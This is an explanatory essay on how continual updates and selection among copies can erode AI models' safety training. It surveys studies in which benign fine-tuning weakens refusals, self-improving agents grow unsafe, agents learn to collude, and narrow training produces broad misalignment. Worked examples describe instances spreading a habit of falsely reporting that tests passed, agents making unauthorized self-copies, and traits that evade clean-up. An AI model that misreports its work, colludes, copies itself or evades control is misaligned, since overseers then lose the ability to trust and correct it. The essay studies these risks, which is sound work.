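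Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had acquired it, and presented the model Grok 4.6 as an early result of their joint work. The coding tool became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor does not seem to have confirmed publicly whether any model in the tool still updates every few hours.

Starting from new weights did not discard what users had contributed. The training of Grok 4.5, an earlier joint model, included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how people work with code and software tools, including exchanges between developers and agents. Composer presumably wrote the agent's side of some of those exchanges. When ByteDance's engineers change a model's design, they similarly retrain it on stored records of what users did. Even with fresh weights, the new model then learns from behaviour that an earlier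 model helped to shape.

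## Experiments on whether safety training survives repeated updates

Cursor has published no figures on whether its updates change what Composer refuses to do. Researchers have measured such changes in controlled experiments since 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples can weaken its refusals, and that as few as ten harmful examples can compromise its safety training. Later researchers confirmed this on newer models, identified some of the most damaging examples and developed training methods that prevent much of the damage. Most of these experiments stop after a single update, so they provide little evidence about a model that changes every night.

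### How much one harmless update can undo

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, imitated a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on their own files. They first gave Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, safety training on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on one customer task (school mathematics, Python programming, or labelling film reviews as positive or negative).

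The experiments measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. It was 66.0% after the mathematics training, 46.4% after the programming training and only 6.2% after the training on film reviews. When a tenth of the customer's examples were harmful, the rates rose to 76.7%, 86.9% and 78.3%. So a company that tested only on film reviews would think harmless updates were fairly safe. The programming result matters more for a coding assistant, especially one whose release tests cover only coding.

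The model may have lost its refusals easily because it had only one round of safety training on 10,000 examples, which is little by commercial standards. But models that their developers had already aligned also lose some of their refusals. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two such models on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

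Gentler training doesn't reliably solve the problem. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning on harmless text in several languages. Gemma 3 1B changed the most. Its compliance with adversarial requests still shifted significantly when the researchers used a quarter of the original value for the setting that scales the fine-tuning's effect.

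### Which harmless examples do the damage

Forgetting is part of the explanation. Bach and colleagues asked why some examples cause more forgetting than others. For each example they measured the size of the gradient, which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. In the payroll example, the gradient was 0.5 when the model gave the right answer a 50% chance, and it would be 0.98 at a 2% chance.

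They then fine-tuned copies of the same model on different fifths of the Dolly data. The fifth with the largest gradients raised Qwen2.5's attack success rate to 18.4%, while the fifth closest to the median gradient raised it to only 5.8%. The high-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers. An aligned chat model tends to answer at length, so a one-word target is far from what it would have written.

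Bach and colleagues suspect that high-gradient examples push the model back towards its state before alignment. Consistent with this, copies trained on these examples ended up closer to the pre-trained model and further from the aligned one, though the differences were modest. When the team checked whether individual gradients pointed towards the pre-trained weights, they found only weak to moderate correlations, confined to the final layer.

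### Training methods that protect refusals

Alssum and colleagues treated safety as the first task in a sequence and the customer's data as the second, then borrowed methods that other researchers had designed to prevent forgetting. The most reliable was Dark Experience Replay (DER). Before the update, the software stores a few hundred harmful requests together with the safety-trained model's logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. During the update it minimises:

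L = (error on the customer's task) + λ × (average of ‖f(x) − z‖²)

Here z is the stored logits for a harmful request x, f(x) is the logits the changing model gives for it now, and λ sets how much the second term counts. Suppose that, for a request for malware, the safety-trained model gave "Sorry" a logit of 5 and "Sure" a logit of 1. If those were the only options, the chance of "Sorry" would be 98%. After some training on payroll code, the logits might be 3 and 2, which would lower that chance to 73%. The model would still usually refuse, but the penalty would already be (3 − 5)² + (2 − 1)² = 5, so training would push the logits back toward their stored values.

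Three of the other methods work differently:

- A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them only to check each step. If a step would increase the error on them, the software removes the part of the step that does so. A step of (1, −2), where safety requires the second weight to rise, becomes (1, 0).
- Learning without Forgetting stores no safety examples. It penalises changes in the model's final internal representation of the customer's own data.
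- Elastic Weight Consolidation estimates how much each weight matters to safety and penalises changes to the important ones.

The table gives the results for mathematics training.

| Method | Attack success, harmless data | Attack success, 10% harmful data | Mathematics score, harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% |
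| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 44.8% | Not tested | 23.8% |

With 10% harmful data, Learning without Forgetting appeared to work as well as DER, but its attack success rate jumped to 55.6% when the harmful share rose to 20%. DER's was still only 4.8% at a harmful share of 30%. DER also kept the attack success rate low in Mistral 7B (7.1%, against 83.7% for ordinary fine-tuning) and Gemma 2B (4.0% against 78.8%). Lisa, an earlier method that limits how far the weights can move, was sometimes slightly safer than DER but reduced mathematics performance more.

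DER also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill a process" on a computer. With 10% harmful data in the mathematics training, the DER model refused 14.4% of such requests, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% with Learning without Forgetting. However, DER needs very little stored data. Reducing the number of stored safety examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate from 2.3% to 3.5%.

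Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, restrict changes both to a layer's weights and to the activity that reaches it from earlier layers, because a change in either can turn a refusal into an answer. Suppose a harmful request produces the activity (1, 0) and the layer's weights are (2, 1), so the output is 2 and the model refuses. Training could safely change the weights to (2, 2), because this request doesn't use the second weight and the output would still be 2. This is the null-space constraint again, used here to protect the model's response to harmful requests. But if training elsewhere in the network also changes the incoming activity to (1, 1), the output becomes 4 and the protection fails.

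The method therefore adds a second restriction. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method identifies the features tied to refusing and penalises any change in them. Across three harmless tasks, this reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 52.5% to 10.8% in Llama 2 7B, from 66.0% to 9.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 42.2% to 10.1% in Gemma 2 9B, without lowering task accuracy. Mistral 7B still gave unsafe answers 24.2% of the time. Protection weakened at higher learning rates, with the unsafe share rising from 35% to 68% in one test. The team tested only explicit harmful requests.

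### Three, four and six updates in a row

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models on four tasks in turn (general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension), starting each stage from the weights produced by the last. Their method drops the examples in each training batch with unusually high or low error, then trains only on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. It needs no safety examples, but adds about 51% to the computation.

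| Attack success, averaged over the four stages | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth of each batch | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| The fifth nearest the median gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The random fifth is a control, because part of any gain could come from training on less data. Choosing by gradient did much better than choosing at random. Training on the fifth with the smallest gradients was safer still, at 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but it lowered task scores by one or two points.

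These averages can't show whether the loss grew from stage to stage. The model might have lost most of its refusals at the first stage and few afterwards. This is plausible because the team put the general instructions first to reduce excessive refusals, so some of the first drop was intended.

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, took three models small enough to run on a laptop and trained each on three tasks in turn, with 500 examples per task. After every task, they compared the model with the original on a fixed set of prompts using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as the probabilities move apart. If the original was evenly split between two tokens and the updated model favours one of them 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37. If the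 updated model is certain of a token to which the original gave a 0.03% chance, it is about 8.

| Divergence from the original | After task 1 (finance) | After task 2 (science) | After task 3 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.02 | 3.68 | 8.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.80 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.27 |

Drift grew at every stage in two of the models, but Qwen moved slightly back towards the original after its second task. The change in drift varied widely between tasks, and arithmetic caused the largest increase in every model, even when the team reversed the order and taught it first. The type of data therefore seems to matter more than the number of updates, at least across three updates.

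The study measured skill rather than safety, and divergence predicted even skill imperfectly. Larger divergence went with lower accuracy in the original order (a correlation of −0.85), but only weakly in the reversed order (−0.29, which could be chance). Qwen's average accuracy stayed high after arithmetic despite the jump in divergence. Part of that jump may reflect a change of format, since the team trained the models to answer arithmetic questions with a bare number and measured divergence only on the first token of each reply.

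In a third approach, the updates themselves are alignment training. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) taught a model six sets of human preferences in sequence and tried to keep it from losing the earlier ones. Each training example pairs a better answer with a worse one. If p is the model's probability of ranking the pair correctly, standard training minimises −log p. LifeAlign multiplies that by (1 − p)², so a pair with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight and a pair with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. Training therefore mostly avoids changing preferences the model has already learned. LifeAlign also replays a sample of old examples. Before saving each update, it shrinks the part that points in the same directions as previous updates, since that part could overwrite them. Li and colleagues report that the model kept earlier preferences better than with existing methods.

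The amount of training probably matters, as well as the number of stages. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports that unpleasant personality traits in fine-tuned models, such as manipulativeness, changed little after small or moderate amounts of training but more visibly after larger amounts. The change also depended heavily on the training objective.

### Agents that adapt from their own results

In the experiments above, researchers chose the training data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that produce their own material for improvement. Some change their weights, while others change only their notes, tools or procedures.

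In a design called Absolute Zero, a model alternates between inventing programming tasks and solving them, and trains on the results. None of this material is explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 200 training steps on two 7-billion-weight models and tested their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually. In one model, extra safety training afterwards raised it only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level at the start of the run. Some runs began from base models, which have not been through the alignment stage, so the decline in those runs was probably not a loss of safety training in the usual sense.

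SEAgent, a second agent whose weights change, operates a computer through its screen and trains on tasks built around its own recent failures. After this training, it carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

Agents with frozen weights also became less safe. A coding agent built on the 480-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies that worked. With those notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat the notes as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%. In another test, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the episode in its memory. By round 60, its unsafe behaviour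 had risen abruptly.

Deleting the refund episode from the service agent's memory would remove the lesson, but a lesson stored in the weights cannot be removed this way. In a related set of 40 test cases, Shao and colleagues found no unsafe behaviour when the models had no memory.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also kept the weights fixed and let the agents learn only from a record of past choices and rewards in their context. In the first test, an agent could solve a mathematics problem with or without a coding tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 units of reward on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one, minus 0.7 units if the agent used the tool or 0.2 if it didn't. Using the tool therefore increased the expected reward on a hard problem if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, but on an easy problem the chance had to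 rise by more than about 42 points.

Han and colleagues gave the agents up to five easy problems, then tested them on hard ones. Qwen3 4B, which they had trained by reinforcement learning to use the tool, used it on 57.3% of hard problems at first and on 17.2% after five easy ones. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, while the untrained version's fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%. The trained model lost a habit through misleading experience, which is far less than the abandonment of its developer's values that the paper's title might suggest.

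### A strategy that spreads between agents

The second test by Han and colleagues is more relevant to populations of agents. Eight agents, all running the same 8-billion-weight model, decide in each round whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grows by 20% if enough agents collude and shrinks by 20% if too few do, while agents that abstain keep what they have. After every round, each agent sees what all the others did and earned. The team had trained some versions of the model not to collude.

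An agent gains on average from colluding only when its chance of success exceeds one half. Suppose each of the other seven agents colludes 36% of the time, independently. An agent that colludes then succeeds 96% of the time if the game requires two colluders, 49% if it requires four and 6% if it requires six. A norm against colluding is therefore much harder to maintain when the game requires few colluders.

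With a threshold of four, the original model colluded 76.8% of the time, and training against collusion reduced the rate to 57.1% with one method and 35.7% with another. Over three rounds, the rates rose again when the threshold was two or four. With thresholds of six or eight, early attempts to collude failed and the agents colluded less.

The strategy spread entirely through text, so clearing the shared record would have returned all eight agents to their starting state. The agents remained the same model throughout. The experiment therefore shows that identical instances can move together towards behaviour that their training discouraged, rather than showing what happens when instances' weights diverge.

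### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but it can also introduce bad behaviour with no obvious connection to the training data, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without any warning to the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set, the rate was about 6%.

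In two control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same kind of insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code itself therefore can't be the whole explanation. A plausible explanation is that the original training strengthened a general tendency to harm the user, because that tendency made the insecure answers more likely.

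*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models on medical advice in which the share of subtly harmful advice ranged from 0% to 100%. Harmful advice clearly shifted the models towards self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests, far more than correct advice did.

Shao and colleagues distinguish these results from their own because researchers had deliberately assembled the insecure code, whereas their own agents went wrong on data the agents had generated themselves. The difference may be small in a live product. If users often accept insecure code because it works, a system that rewards accepted code will train on some of the same kind of material. The GPT-4o experiment does not show whether a small share of insecure code, mixed into ordinary sessions, would be enough to cause broad misalignment.

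### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from data that doesn't appear to contain it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that was not purely numerical, then fine-tuned a fresh "student" copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The team also tested a misaligned teacher and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of unrelated questions, compared with under 1% for the controls.

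The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. To see why, suppose a model's number output is w₁ + w₂ and its liking for owls is w₂, with both weights starting at 1. Training raises the teacher's w₂ to 2, so its number output becomes 3. A student that starts from (1, 1) and learns to output 3 raises both weights equally, to (1.5, 1.5). Its liking for owls rises from 1 to 1.5, although it was trained only on numbers. In a model from another family, the weights that produce numbers would be connected to owls differently, so copying the numbers would not move its preferences in the same direction.

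Instances of one released model share an origin. If each learned separately and a company then trained some of them on text that others had written, they would meet this condition for transfer, at least until their weights had moved far apart. The experiment used a single deliberate transfer of thousands of examples, so it is unknown how strong the effect would be in a mixture of ordinary sessions.

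### How many updates, and how many copies

The experiments with successive changes are short compared with what a product could go through. At one update every five hours, the pace Cursor described, six updates take 30 hours.

| Experiment | What changes | Length of the series | Did the change build up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | Weights | One update after safety training | Not measured |
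| Peng and colleagues | Weights | One update | Not measured |
| Bach and colleagues | Weights | Four tasks | Hidden by averaging over stages |
| Paula and colleagues | Weights | Three tasks | In two of three models, but as general drift, not loss of safety |
| Shao and colleagues, Absolute Zero | Weights | 200 training steps in one run | Yes, gradually |
| Shao and colleagues, service agent | Memory | 100 rounds | A sudden change by round 60 |
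| Han and colleagues, eight agents | Shared text record | Three rounds | Yes, when collusion was easy |

The 200 steps of Absolute Zero give the best evidence that a loss of safety can accumulate in the weights. But these were small steps within one training run, with no release gate to reject bad versions. Even a gate might miss changes that small, because test results are noisy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* warns that a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% may be only noise. In samples of 1,000 answers, that is an increase from four to nine.

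DER and the other protective methods have also not been tested over a long series of updates. Their stored answers came from the safety-trained model and were used for only one update. If a company replaced them with answers from the latest checkpoint each time, the new answers would reflect any safety already lost. Keeping the original answers would avoid this, but Alssum and colleagues did not test how well 250 of them would preserve a model's safety training after a hundred updates.

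None of these studies followed a population of instances whose weights diverged. An experiment equivalent to the 90 amoeba lines would take many copies of one aligned checkpoint, update each on a different user's sessions for months, and regularly measure how far each had moved from the original and from the others. It could show whether the copies stop refusing the same requests or different ones, which a study of a single model cannot show.

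## When online learning counts as evolution: conditions and models

If a company let many copies of one checkpoint learn from different users for months, each copy would change through online learning, updating itself as data arrived. The population could also change because the company started more new instances from some copies than from others. Biologists call this selection when the number of new instances depends on how the copies differ. Online learning can happen without selection, which evolution by natural selection requires.

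### Three conditions and an equation

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970. The members of a population must differ (variation), their offspring must resemble them (heredity), and some kinds must leave more offspring than others (unequal reproduction). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to computer programs. An instance of a model reproduces, in this sense, when software starts new instances from its weights.

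Around the same time, the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is some tendency of an instance, such as the share of coding tasks on which it skips the tests. The variable w is the number of successors that start from its weights, and Δz is the difference in z between those successors and the instance they came from. A bar or E marks an average over the population.

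The covariance term measures selection. Cov(w, z) is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, so it is positive when instances that skip more tests also leave more successors. The other term measures transmission, meaning any change between an instance and its successors, including change from learning.

Suppose four instances skip the tests on 10%, 10%, 10% and 50% of tasks, an average of 20%. The company starts one successor from each of the first two, none from the third and two from the fourth. The average of w × z is (10 + 10 + 0 + 100)/4 = 30, and the product of the averages is 1 × 20 = 20. Selection contributes the difference, 10 percentage points. The table compares this with three other cases.

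| What the company does | Selection | Transmission | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies unequally, and the copies are exact | +10 | 0 | 30% |
| Copies each instance once, and training adds 10 points to each | 0 | +10 | 30% |
| Copies unequally, and training takes 10 points off each copy | +10 | −10 | 20% |
| Copies unequally, but every copy restarts from a reference checkpoint that skips 10% | +10 | −20 | 10% |

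The first two cases have the same average but different causes. In the third, the average hasn't moved, but half the instances now skip the tests on 40% of tasks and the other half never do. A company that tracked only the average would miss this. In the last case, some instances are still more popular than others, but because of the reset their successors inherit nothing from them, so popularity has no lasting effect.

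*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, works through a case in which only selection operates. One type of agent creates an unauthorized copy in 1% of its opportunities and another in 51%. The riskier type starts as a tenth of the population and leaves twice as many descendants. The average rate rises from 6% to about 10% after one generation and 16% after two, exceeding a limit of 11%. Neither type has changed its behaviour, so retesting each type would reveal nothing new. The example is arithmetic on invented numbers, so it shows that this can happen but not whether it does.

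### Why one model that learns does not evolve

Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, normally works on a single set of weights. A shared lineage therefore has only one checkpoint at a time. The covariance in a population of one is zero, so all the change is transmission. Running five thousand instances from the same file makes no difference, because they have identical weights and therefore the same z, however unevenly customers use them.

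A model that its developer retrains on users' data accumulates improvements without reproducing. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) calls this "persistence without descent" in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He compares it to the inheritance of acquired traits, the idea associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and classes it as non-Darwinian. He thinks present language models broadly fit the description.

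Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it favours some responses over others. In one simple version, the probability p of a response changes on average in proportion to p(r − r̄), where r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Biologists use the same formula for the spread of a type that reproduces faster than average. Here, possible responses compete within one set of weights, so the formula describes learning by trial and error. Such learning can still produce unwanted behaviour, as when Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions.

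### Where selection enters

Selection begins as soon as a company has several versions of a model and keeps only some of them. Suppose it trains five checkpoints overnight, each with different settings, and releases the one with the best coding score. Every copy in the next generation then descends from that checkpoint. The company has selected for a high coding score and for any traits that happened to accompany it, such as weaker refusals. A release gate that compares one candidate with the current version is also a form of selection, though between only two versions.

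An A/B test lets users' reactions do the scoring, which is how selection came to favour the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew.

In these cases one version replaces all the others at release. If a company instead lets instances keep their own weights and starts new ones from whichever have done well, several variants can exist side by side, and a small advantage can compound.

### A variant with a 5% advantage

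All the numbers in this example are assumptions. A company runs 100,000 instances, and each keeps what it learns in its own weights. At every update, the software replaces some instances with copies of others, copying those with good ratings more often. One instance in 1,000 carries a variant, such as a habit of reporting that tests passed without running them. Users like the quick results, so the software copies carriers 5% more often than the rest. Updates come every five hours, which was Cursor's pace for Composer. This could not happen to Composer in the form Cursor described, because Cursor gave the same checkpoint to everyone who used the setting.

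Each update multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.05. The ratio starts at 1/999, so after t updates it is 1.05ᵗ/999.

| Updates | Time | Share of instances with the variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0.1% |
| 24 | 5 days | 0.32% |
| 48 | 10 days | 1.0% |
| 97 | 20 days | 10% |
| 142 | 30 days | 51% |
| 236 | 49 days | 99% |

An engineer who examined 100 random instances after five days would have a 72% chance of finding none with the habit. Three and a half weeks later, most instances would have it. Copying alone is enough to spread the habit this far, even if the instances learn nothing during those weeks.

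A variant that began in a single instance would be less of a threat. When chance decides which instances the software copies, a lone carrier's variant usually disappears within a few rounds, even with a 5% advantage. By a standard calculation in population genetics, it has only about a 9% chance of lasting. With 100 carriers at the start, as here, the variant is almost certain to survive.

After five days, the company could return every instance to a reference checkpoint that lacks the variant's habit. This would remove the variant completely, along with everything useful the instances had learned. If the checkpoint already had the habit, the reset would give it to every instance.

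Or it could pick one instance at random and restart the whole population from it. This keeps whatever that instance learned. There is a 99.7% chance that the instance doesn't carry the variant, but if it does, all 100,000 instances get it, so the expected share is still 0.32%. The restart makes the population uniform, as starting from a single cell did for the amoebae, but it doesn't bring back the tested original.

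If the company restarted from a random instance every five days, and the variant reappeared in one instance in 1,000 each time, the chance of choosing a carrier at least once in a year would be about 21%. After that, picking another instance would not help, because they would all have the variant. Choosing the best-rated instance would be riskier than choosing at random, because carriers get better ratings.

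### One lineage, separate lineages or a merge

The three ways of organising updates satisfy Lewontin's conditions to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Do instances differ in lasting ways? | Do successors inherit the differences? | Do some leave more successors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared lineage | No | There are none to inherit | Only if the company chooses among rival checkpoints |
| Separate lineages | Yes | Yes | Only if some versions end sooner or the company copies some more than others |
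| Separate learning, then merging | Until each merge | In diluted form | Only if the company gives some updates more influence |

A model with a single lineage shared by all its users learns from all of them but evolves very little. Every instance begins each cycle with the same weights, so a variant cannot persist in 0.3% of the population and spread. A harmful change to the shared weights can still reach every instance at once.

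Separate lineages vary and inherit, but that isn't enough for selection. If every customer's version continues, each leaves exactly one successor per update, and the versions drift apart without competing. Cancellations introduce some selection. Suppose 10% of customers have a flattering version and 2% of them cancel each month, compared with 4% of other customers. After a year, flattering versions make up 12.5% of the remaining versions. The effect would grow faster if the company also started each new customer from a copy of an existing customer's version, because successful versions would multiply as well as last longer.

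Merging mostly works against selection. After plain averaging, every instance starts the next round with the same diluted changes. If the company merged 1,000 instances and gave a well-rated one 5% more influence, its changes would have a weight of about 0.105% instead of 0.1%. The merge would then make all the instances identical, so the advantage would not compound. It compounds only when differences between instances survive from one round to the next.

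### What open-ended evolution would require

Even in the worked example, evolution soon stops. Once every instance has the variant, selection has no differences left to act on, and the covariance falls to zero. Open-ended evolution would need a continuing supply of new heritable variants. The weights would also need room for them, which is doubtful in a network that has lost some of its capacity to learn.

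The standard of success would have to keep changing too. A fixed benchmark stops distinguishing between versions once most of them score near the top. In Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. What helped one program depended on what the others did, so new parasites led to new defences. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets Lewontin's three conditions, since its agents differ, pass on their code and leave unequal numbers of children, but its standard of success was a fixed set of programming tests.

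Learning can be open-ended without Darwinian evolution. People invent new fields of knowledge within one lifetime, while their genes hardly change. A model in a single shared lineage could in principle also go on learning new things for years without evolving. Open-ended evolution within a model's lifetime would need many instances with lasting differences, some copied more than others, and a steady supply of novelty. None of the continual learning systems described earlier has shown all of these together.

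### Competition between companies

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the same logic to whole AI products. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects companies to use many AI agents, abandon those that do badly and copy those that do well. He expects this competition to favour agents with undesirable traits. One of his hypothetical examples compares an agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and companies that insist on the stricter rule may lose business.

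Hendrycks also argues that the number of generations matters more than the time they take. Continual learning could add many generations, since updates every five hours add up to about 1,750 a year, but an update counts as a generation of selection only if versions compete at that point. A shared lineage with no rival checkpoints keeps learning but undergoes no selection.

Hendrycks argues persuasively that companies' choices shape which AI systems spread, but his prediction about which traits those choices will favor is less persuasive. Customers also pay for obedience, reliability and freedom from legal trouble, and he supports the prediction with reasoning and invented scenarios, not measurements of which agents companies keep.

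### Breeding or natural selection: the exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warned in PNAS about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control weakens. They argue that selection for copying in ecosystem scenarios reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

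They also worry about breeding. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect human control of the animals' reproduction, but AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system escape control. The centre, where Szathmáry works, also relays a warning that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

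Suppose agents are copying themselves on the internet, and each clean-up removes 90% of ordinary agents but only half of those with an evasive trait. If both types then multiply at the same rate, the evasive agents gain a fivefold advantage per round. Starting from one agent in 1,000, they would become the majority after five clean-ups, compared with 142 updates for the 5% advantage in the earlier example.

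The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July with a letter called *Domesticated, not feral*. In a longer version of the argument, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he accepts that breeding and blind evolution both satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but thinks the difference between them is what matters. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, people chose the tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. Companies and customers select AI systems for being helpful and obedient, and he expects this to produce the opposite of selfishness.

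Müller and his co-authors objected that nobody controls selection centrally. Companies may select for docility, but social media platforms may select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Dog owners with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, and no single type took over. A bad breeder can do real harm, but the harm comes from what that person wants. He also rejects the link between intelligence and loss of control, since chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control.

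The chess example is weak evidence, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. A coding agent can run commands, edit files and sometimes start other agents, so greater skill gives it more ways to get around a restriction.

Boudry's argument about deception is stronger. Deception evolves when deceivers leave more offspring than honest rivals, and *What Does AI Want?* argues that a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is true of a frozen model, but less true of one that a company retrains on users' approval, because a misleading answer that pleases a user can shape the next checkpoint. And if the company copies well-rated instances, as in the worked example, an instance that earns good ratings by reporting false test results leaves more successors. The habit then spreads through a rating system that people chose, although nobody chose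 the habit itself.

The company does control the copying, so Boudry could reply that this is still domestication. But "domesticated" would then cover populations that have moved well away from the behaviour their developer tested. Breeders can also produce results they didn't intend, especially when they look only at outward behaviour. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that evaluators will increasingly have to judge complex systems by outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Boudry concedes that this is a risk, and notes that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years.

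The two sides also disagree about when to act. Müller and his co-authors cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. Self-copying meets only part of Lewontin's conditions, and evidence is still missing that inherited differences between the copies affect which of them spread. Müller and his co-authors argue that the stakes justify acting before that evidence is available. Boudry distrusts the precautionary principle because he thinks it has delayed useful technologies such as nuclear power. He expects an arms race between rogue agents and defenders, much like the one over computer viruses, with neither side winning permanently.

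Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree mainly about whether present methods are bringing uncontrolled evolution close. For ordinary products, the evidence so far favours Boudry, since in the products described earlier the company decides which checkpoint its users get. But Boudry's argument is less reassuring about a company that copies its own learning instances, because unwanted traits can spread among the copies while the company remains fully in charge.

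Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess a system by checking whether it can create instances by itself, whether its changes persist and pass to later versions, how variation arises, what selects among variants, and what access it has to browsers, cloud computers or other tools. A coding assistant in a shared lineage already has several of these properties, since it keeps its changes, learns from rewards and can run commands.

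A checklist of properties doesn't capture how fast a variant spreads, though. In the worked example, a variant with a 5% copying advantage takes a month to exceed half the population. With a 0.5% advantage, it would take more than nine months, which gives a company many more chances to notice it.

### People and AI as one evolving unit

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider a different population, made up of people and the AI systems they depend on. They ask whether the two could become so closely linked that selection acts on them together. Something similar happened early in the history of life, when one microbe began living inside another. Their descendants became the complex cell, and the inner microbe became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its own genes.

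In his 2026 article, Rainey describes three routes to such a merger. In one, a central AI system might never reproduce but still affect which people and groups do well. This route is the closest to a shared lineage, and Rainey says it changes the conditions for human evolution without creating a new evolving unit. Another would need AI lineages that reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people.

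The remaining route does not require an independent AI. If society ensured that every child received an AI system derived from the ones their parents used, families and their AI systems would pass on traits together. Selection could then act on differences in how well each family and its AI systems worked together. Rainey suggests that businesses might reach a similar point if they stored their routines in AI systems that could be copied to found new firms. He warns that people might not end up in control of the resulting unit, just as the mitochondrion did not end up in control of the cell. He calls the analysis speculative.

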